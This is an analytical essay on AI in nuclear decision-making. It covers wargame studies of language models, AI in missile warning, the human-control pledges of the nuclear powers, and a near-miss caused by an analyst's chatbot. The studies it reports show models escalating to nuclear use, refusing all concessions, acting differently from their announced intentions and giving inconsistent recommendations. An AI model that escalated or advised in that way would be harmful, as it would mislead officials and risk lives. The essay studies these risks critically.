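Researchers can now test how an AI adviser might behave instead of relying on experts' guesses. Rivera and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of invented countries. Most models escalated, with sudden jumps and, in rare cases, nuclear use, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Chernavskikh and Palayer cite the Rivera study as evidence that models escalate more than people do, but Jensen and colleagues credit that comparison to Lamparth and colleagues, whose game between the United States and China had no nuclear options.

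In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games. On every turn, each model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering.

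The games reached all-out nuclear attack three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step, and a rule that simulated accidents raised that to an all-out attack. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

These results are weaker evidence about real advice than the 95% figure makes them seem. The models played leaders rather than advising them, and the rules rewarded aggression because whoever escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions and calls the scenarios deliberately artificial.

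Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, cast nine models as advisers to a side that had nuclear weapons, against an enemy that had none, in a scenario where a launch guaranteed victory. In one version their side was already certain to win, so the attack was unnecessary. With an English prompt, GPT-5.2 and three other models still launched in every run, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs. Adding an instruction to write its analysis in English raised the rate to 93%, while specifying Japanese instead lowered it slightly to 37%. Advice that changes this much with the language of the analysis is hard to rely on.

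Jensen and colleagues ran a test closer to the way an official might consult a model. They asked eight models to recommend a course of action for real countries in 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. Recommendations to use nuclear weapons made up less than 2% of each model's answers to the escalation questions. Recommendations to make threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

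GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games and launched in every English run of Touchent's test, but it almost never recommended nuclear use in Jensen and colleagues' study. Its choices evidently depend far more on the set-up of the test than on any fixed tendency to use or avoid nuclear weapons, so none of these rates can predict what a model would advise in a real crisis.

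The inconsistency of the answers is more relevant to real advice. Jensen and colleagues asked each model each question five times, changing only the order of the options, and all five answers agreed on just 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. An official would have to ask more than once to discover this, and even a consistent answer could still be bad. Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also recommended nuclear use most often.

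The study has no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show whether experts would be steadier. Its multiple-choice questions left out options such as asking for more information or consulting allies. None of the three experiments tested whether a model's advice would change a person's decision, which is the central worry about a trusted adviser.

### AI in nuclear systems by late 2026

In 2026, the Pentagon used AI mainly outside nuclear command. Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in June, in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Work continued on AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). In August, TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI* (2026) reported that the Air Force was seeking a single AI interface for Minuteman III missile maintenance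 data scattered across 60 systems.

Intelligence analysis and early warning matter more for the risk of war, because they shape what leaders believe about an attack. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes two American projects. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence to find threats that analysts might miss. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile, in order to reduce false tracks. Agahi adds that AI could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of known missiles, or detect a faulty sensor from unusual readings.

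Such checks could prevent some false alarms and give leaders more time. Geist and Lohn regard more reliable warning as one of AI's main potential benefits, though they caution that a government confident in its ability to predict escalation might take more risks. Agahi notes that detecting a launch is easier than judging whether it is a real threat, because that judgment requires political and military context that the software may lack.

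A better filter would also leave officers with a difficult judgment. The invented rates used earlier for the automated response were one serious false alarm every five years and a 0.1% yearly chance of attack. Over 1,000 years, that means about 200 false alarms and one real attack. A filter that correctly classified 99% of both would cut the false alarms to two, but an alarm that passed the filter would still be false about two times in three. Officers who knew the filter's record might be much too ready to believe it.

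The filter would also dismiss one real attack in 100. A country with missile submarines at sea could still retaliate after that mistake, but it could not call back missiles launched in response to a false alarm.

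## What the promises of human control commit states to

Software that filters missile warnings would shape what a president believes but leave the launch order to people. Most government promises about human control would allow such software because they cover only the launch order, not the information used to decide whether to give it.

All five countries that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear powers have promised human control, and so have India and Pakistan. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists the wordings side by side and has none from Israel or North Korea.

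### What the United States has promised

The broadest American promise is in the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, which set out the Biden administration's nuclear strategy in October 2022. The review commits the United States to keeping a person in the loop during "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions about starting or ending nuclear use. "Informing" covers what the president learns before deciding, which would include a warning of attack, and "executing" covers the steps between the president's order and the launch.

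The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar promise in a joint paper dated 29 July 2022 for that year's NPT review conference. The paper also covers informing and executing decisions to use nuclear weapons, but calls for "human control and involvement" instead of a human in the loop. That wording is looser, since an officer who can only stop a machine is arguably involved.

"Human in the loop" is hard to define for systems that handle information. The Pentagon wrote its 2012 definition for weapons, and it requires a person to select the targets and authorise the attack, but a missile warning involves neither step. For warnings, a promise to keep a human in the loop might require an officer to check the raw sensor data, or only to read a finished assessment before passing it on.

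In October 2024 the Biden administration made the promise a rule for its own agencies. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) reports that a new framework banned them from using AI to remove the human in the loop from these actions. Agencies could seek waivers for some other uses of AI, but not for this one.

Congress used narrower wording in Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, which says the use of AI "should not compromise" the principle that executing a president's decision on nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions". This covers carrying out the president's decisions but not informing them. Section 1638 stands until Congress changes it, whereas a new president can replace a posture review. However, the section is a statement of policy, and "should not" is weaker than a ban.

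In its May report to the 2026 NPT review conference, the Trump administration promises a human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing the President's decisions". This wording restores the reference to informing but drops the 2022 phrase "all actions critical to". The 2022 wording calls for a person at each critical step, while one person somewhere in the process could arguably satisfy the 2026 wording. The Arms Control Association treats the report as a reaffirmation, and the change may be only editorial.

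### The Biden–Xi sentence

When Biden met Xi Jinping in Lima on 16 November 2024, both leaders affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House account. That sentence is in a paragraph about AI but does not mention AI, so read literally it covers any kind of automation.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters at a White House briefing that this was the first such statement by the two countries. The leaders had not agreed on it a year earlier in Woodside, California, where they decided to work together on AI risk. A reporter asked why China had accepted the sentence after refusing two months earlier to join the "Blueprint for Action", an agreement from a summit in Seoul on responsible military AI. Sullivan left that question to Beijing. The Blueprint repeated the 2022 joint paper's language about informing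 and executing. The Lima sentence requires less, which may have made it easier for China to accept.

China seems to have recorded the commitment as well. In a 2025 SIPRI report, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues cite the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting as a source for it.

The sentence is a political commitment, not a treaty. It defines no terms and provides for no inspections or penalties. When a reporter asked whether Trump would carry it out, Sullivan said he had no assurances.

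### Russia, China, India and Pakistan

Russia told the 2026 NPT conference that human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role" in its handling of nuclear weapons, under strict oversight by its top leaders. In December 2024 it had objected to putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them clearly.

China's November 2025 white paper on arms control calls for people to take "the ultimate responsibility" and for human control of "all relevant weapons systems". Responsibility alone is a weak commitment, since a leader could accept responsibility for a system that launched weapons automatically.

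India's foreign secretary said in February 2026 that decisions about nuclear weapons would remain under human control. Pakistan supports "meaningful human control" over decisions to use them and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse the principle. Pakistan also endorsed the Seoul blueprint, so it formally accepts human involvement in informing a decision. India's statement does not mention such involvement.

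### The Shenzhen talks of November 2026

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. He said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" and that both sides accepted that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Unlike the Lima sentence, the agreement he described covers conventional operations, but "involved" is weaker than "control", and Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons.

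Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.) China's account did mention keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*, but that line is about AI in general. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The evidence for the specific military commitment is therefore Bessent's description.

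### Four test cases

No court or joint commission has interpreted any of these texts, so the answers in the table are plain readings of the words.

| Case | 2022 posture review | Biden–Xi sentence | Section 1638 | Shenzhen, as Bessent described it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine launches on its own assessment | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| Lowther and McGiffin's system carries out a predetermined response | Forbids | Unclear | Forbids, unless people still fire the missiles | Probably forbids |
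| Perimeter with its bunker crew | Unclear | Unclear | Does not apply without AI | Does not apply without AI |
| A president approves a strike on an AI-written warning | Forbids if nobody checks the warning | Permits | Permits | Permits |

A machine that launches on its own assessment would clearly break the promises, because both American texts assume that the president decides, and no president would have decided. If switching the machine on counted as making the decision, as someone could argue, the promises would forbid almost nothing.

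Lowther and McGiffin's system is harder to classify because the president would have approved the response beforehand. According to the Department of Defense, the president already approves the guidance on nuclear use in advance, and the defence secretary reviews and approves every plan. But nobody carries out a plan until the president orders it, whereas under the 2019 proposal a machine would give that order.

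The Lima sentence does not specify whether "the decision to use nuclear weapons" means choosing the response, which a person would control, or judging that the time has come, which a machine would control. The 2022 wording is clearer, since detecting the attack and sending the order are both critical to executing the president's decision, and no person would take part in either. Section 1638 leaves a gap because if ordinary missile crews turned their keys on the machine's order, there would be positive human action in the execution even though nobody had judged the attack to be real.

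Perimeter, as far as outsiders know, ran on conventional automation, so a promise about AI would not cover it. The 2022 promise and the Lima sentence do not mention AI and could apply to a system like it. Much would depend on whether the crew were free to refuse. If they were, a person authorised the launch, but if they only followed a procedure, the last human decision was the leaders' choice to activate the system. Even with a crew free to refuse, the 2022 wording might rule out an American version of Perimeter if sensors alone established that a nuclear weapon had exploded. Russia could say that Perimeter fits its own promise, because Russian leaders would have to switch the system on.

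A president who approves a strike on the basis of an AI-written warning still makes the decision, which satisfies any promise that covers only the decision or its execution. In the American promises, only the word "informing" covers this case, and having an officer read the warning and forward it might be enough to comply.

### When a person only ratifies

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. One of CNN's four anonymous sources called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". American forces prepared to intercept the ship, according to The Straits Times'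 *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Military planes were already in the air, as Keating (2026) notes in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, when the forces called off the operation because officials had found that an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

A rule like the 2022 promise would not have prevented this, because humans were already in the loop when an analyst used the chatbot and officers prepared the operation. Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias, which is plausible, but CNN did not establish exactly how the analyst used the chatbot or how officials discovered the mistake. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad analysts failed to question their sources long before AI. She thinks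 AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from.

People did eventually catch the error, which counts in favour of human checks, but they had more time than a missile warning would allow. Su and colleagues cite an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, who said that in May 2025 Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. In that time, an officer could do little more than accept or reject a program's answer. A leader who retaliated because of that answer would still formally have kept Pakistan's promise of human control over the decision.

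Approval can also become a formality in conventional war. Keating cites reporting by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that soldiers early in the Gaza war often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that picked bombing targets, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. Su and colleagues worry that operators may come to mistake a machine's suggestion for their own judgment. This would be harder to detect, because asking operators whether they had made the decision themselves would not reveal the problem.

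### Building on a modest rule

At the White House briefing, Sullivan presented the Lima sentence as a beginning, saying that "you need to start somewhere" and then build from basic principles. He worried about the longer-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could agree on basically nothing about either technology, though he did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI.

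This is a reasonable defence of a modest rule. The two countries give up little by accepting it, and a government that later automated its launches would have to break a public promise. The American pledge to keep a human in the loop has also survived a change of president. But nobody was about to do what the rule bans, so it lowers the present risk very little, and its value depends on what governments add to it.

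As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on applying the principle of human control. In September the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Nuclear warning systems would be an obvious subject for the dialogue.

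International discussion has centred on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to SIPRI's March 2025 paper *Advancing governance at the nexus of artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons*. Su and colleagues at SIPRI, who cite that paper in their October report, want nuclear-armed states to define which actions must stay under human oversight and to identify which features of AI systems they find destabilising. Safety standards and reliability testing would support whatever principles the states agreed on.

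Even agreeing on terms will take work, because two governments could promise human control of NC3 and mean different things by it. Su and colleagues point out that in China NC3 refers mainly to software for command and control, whereas the American definition also includes situational awareness, planning and the direction of forces.

A government can also examine its own systems without waiting for an agreement. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams calls for new fail-safe reviews in every country with nuclear weapons. These are independent, periodic examinations meant to minimise the risk of accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised nuclear use. Past reviews may have assumed that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. Williams thinks AI may invalidate both assumptions.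 She adds that developers of advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand the models.

A review of this kind could trace a warning from the sensor to the president and find where, if anywhere, a person really checks it. That would give "informing" a practical meaning, which the 2022 promise does not.

### Checking what cannot be seen

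A fail-safe review would mainly reassure the government that conducted it, since rivals would be unlikely to see the full results. They could not easily inspect the software either. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a government would hesitate to show an enemy its code, and engineers could change a program as soon as the inspectors left. Outsiders still do not know how much freedom Perimeter's crew had, even though a question about people and procedures should be easier to answer than one about code.

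The lack of verification matters less for some promises than for others. Leaders have their own reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear war, so they may keep that promise even if nobody can check. They have much less reason to keep AI out of warning and analysis, where faster software may look like an advantage over a rival. To verify a promise of human control over the information used in nuclear decisions, an outsider would need to know what a president had read and who had checked it, and no nuclear-armed state is likely to disclose that.
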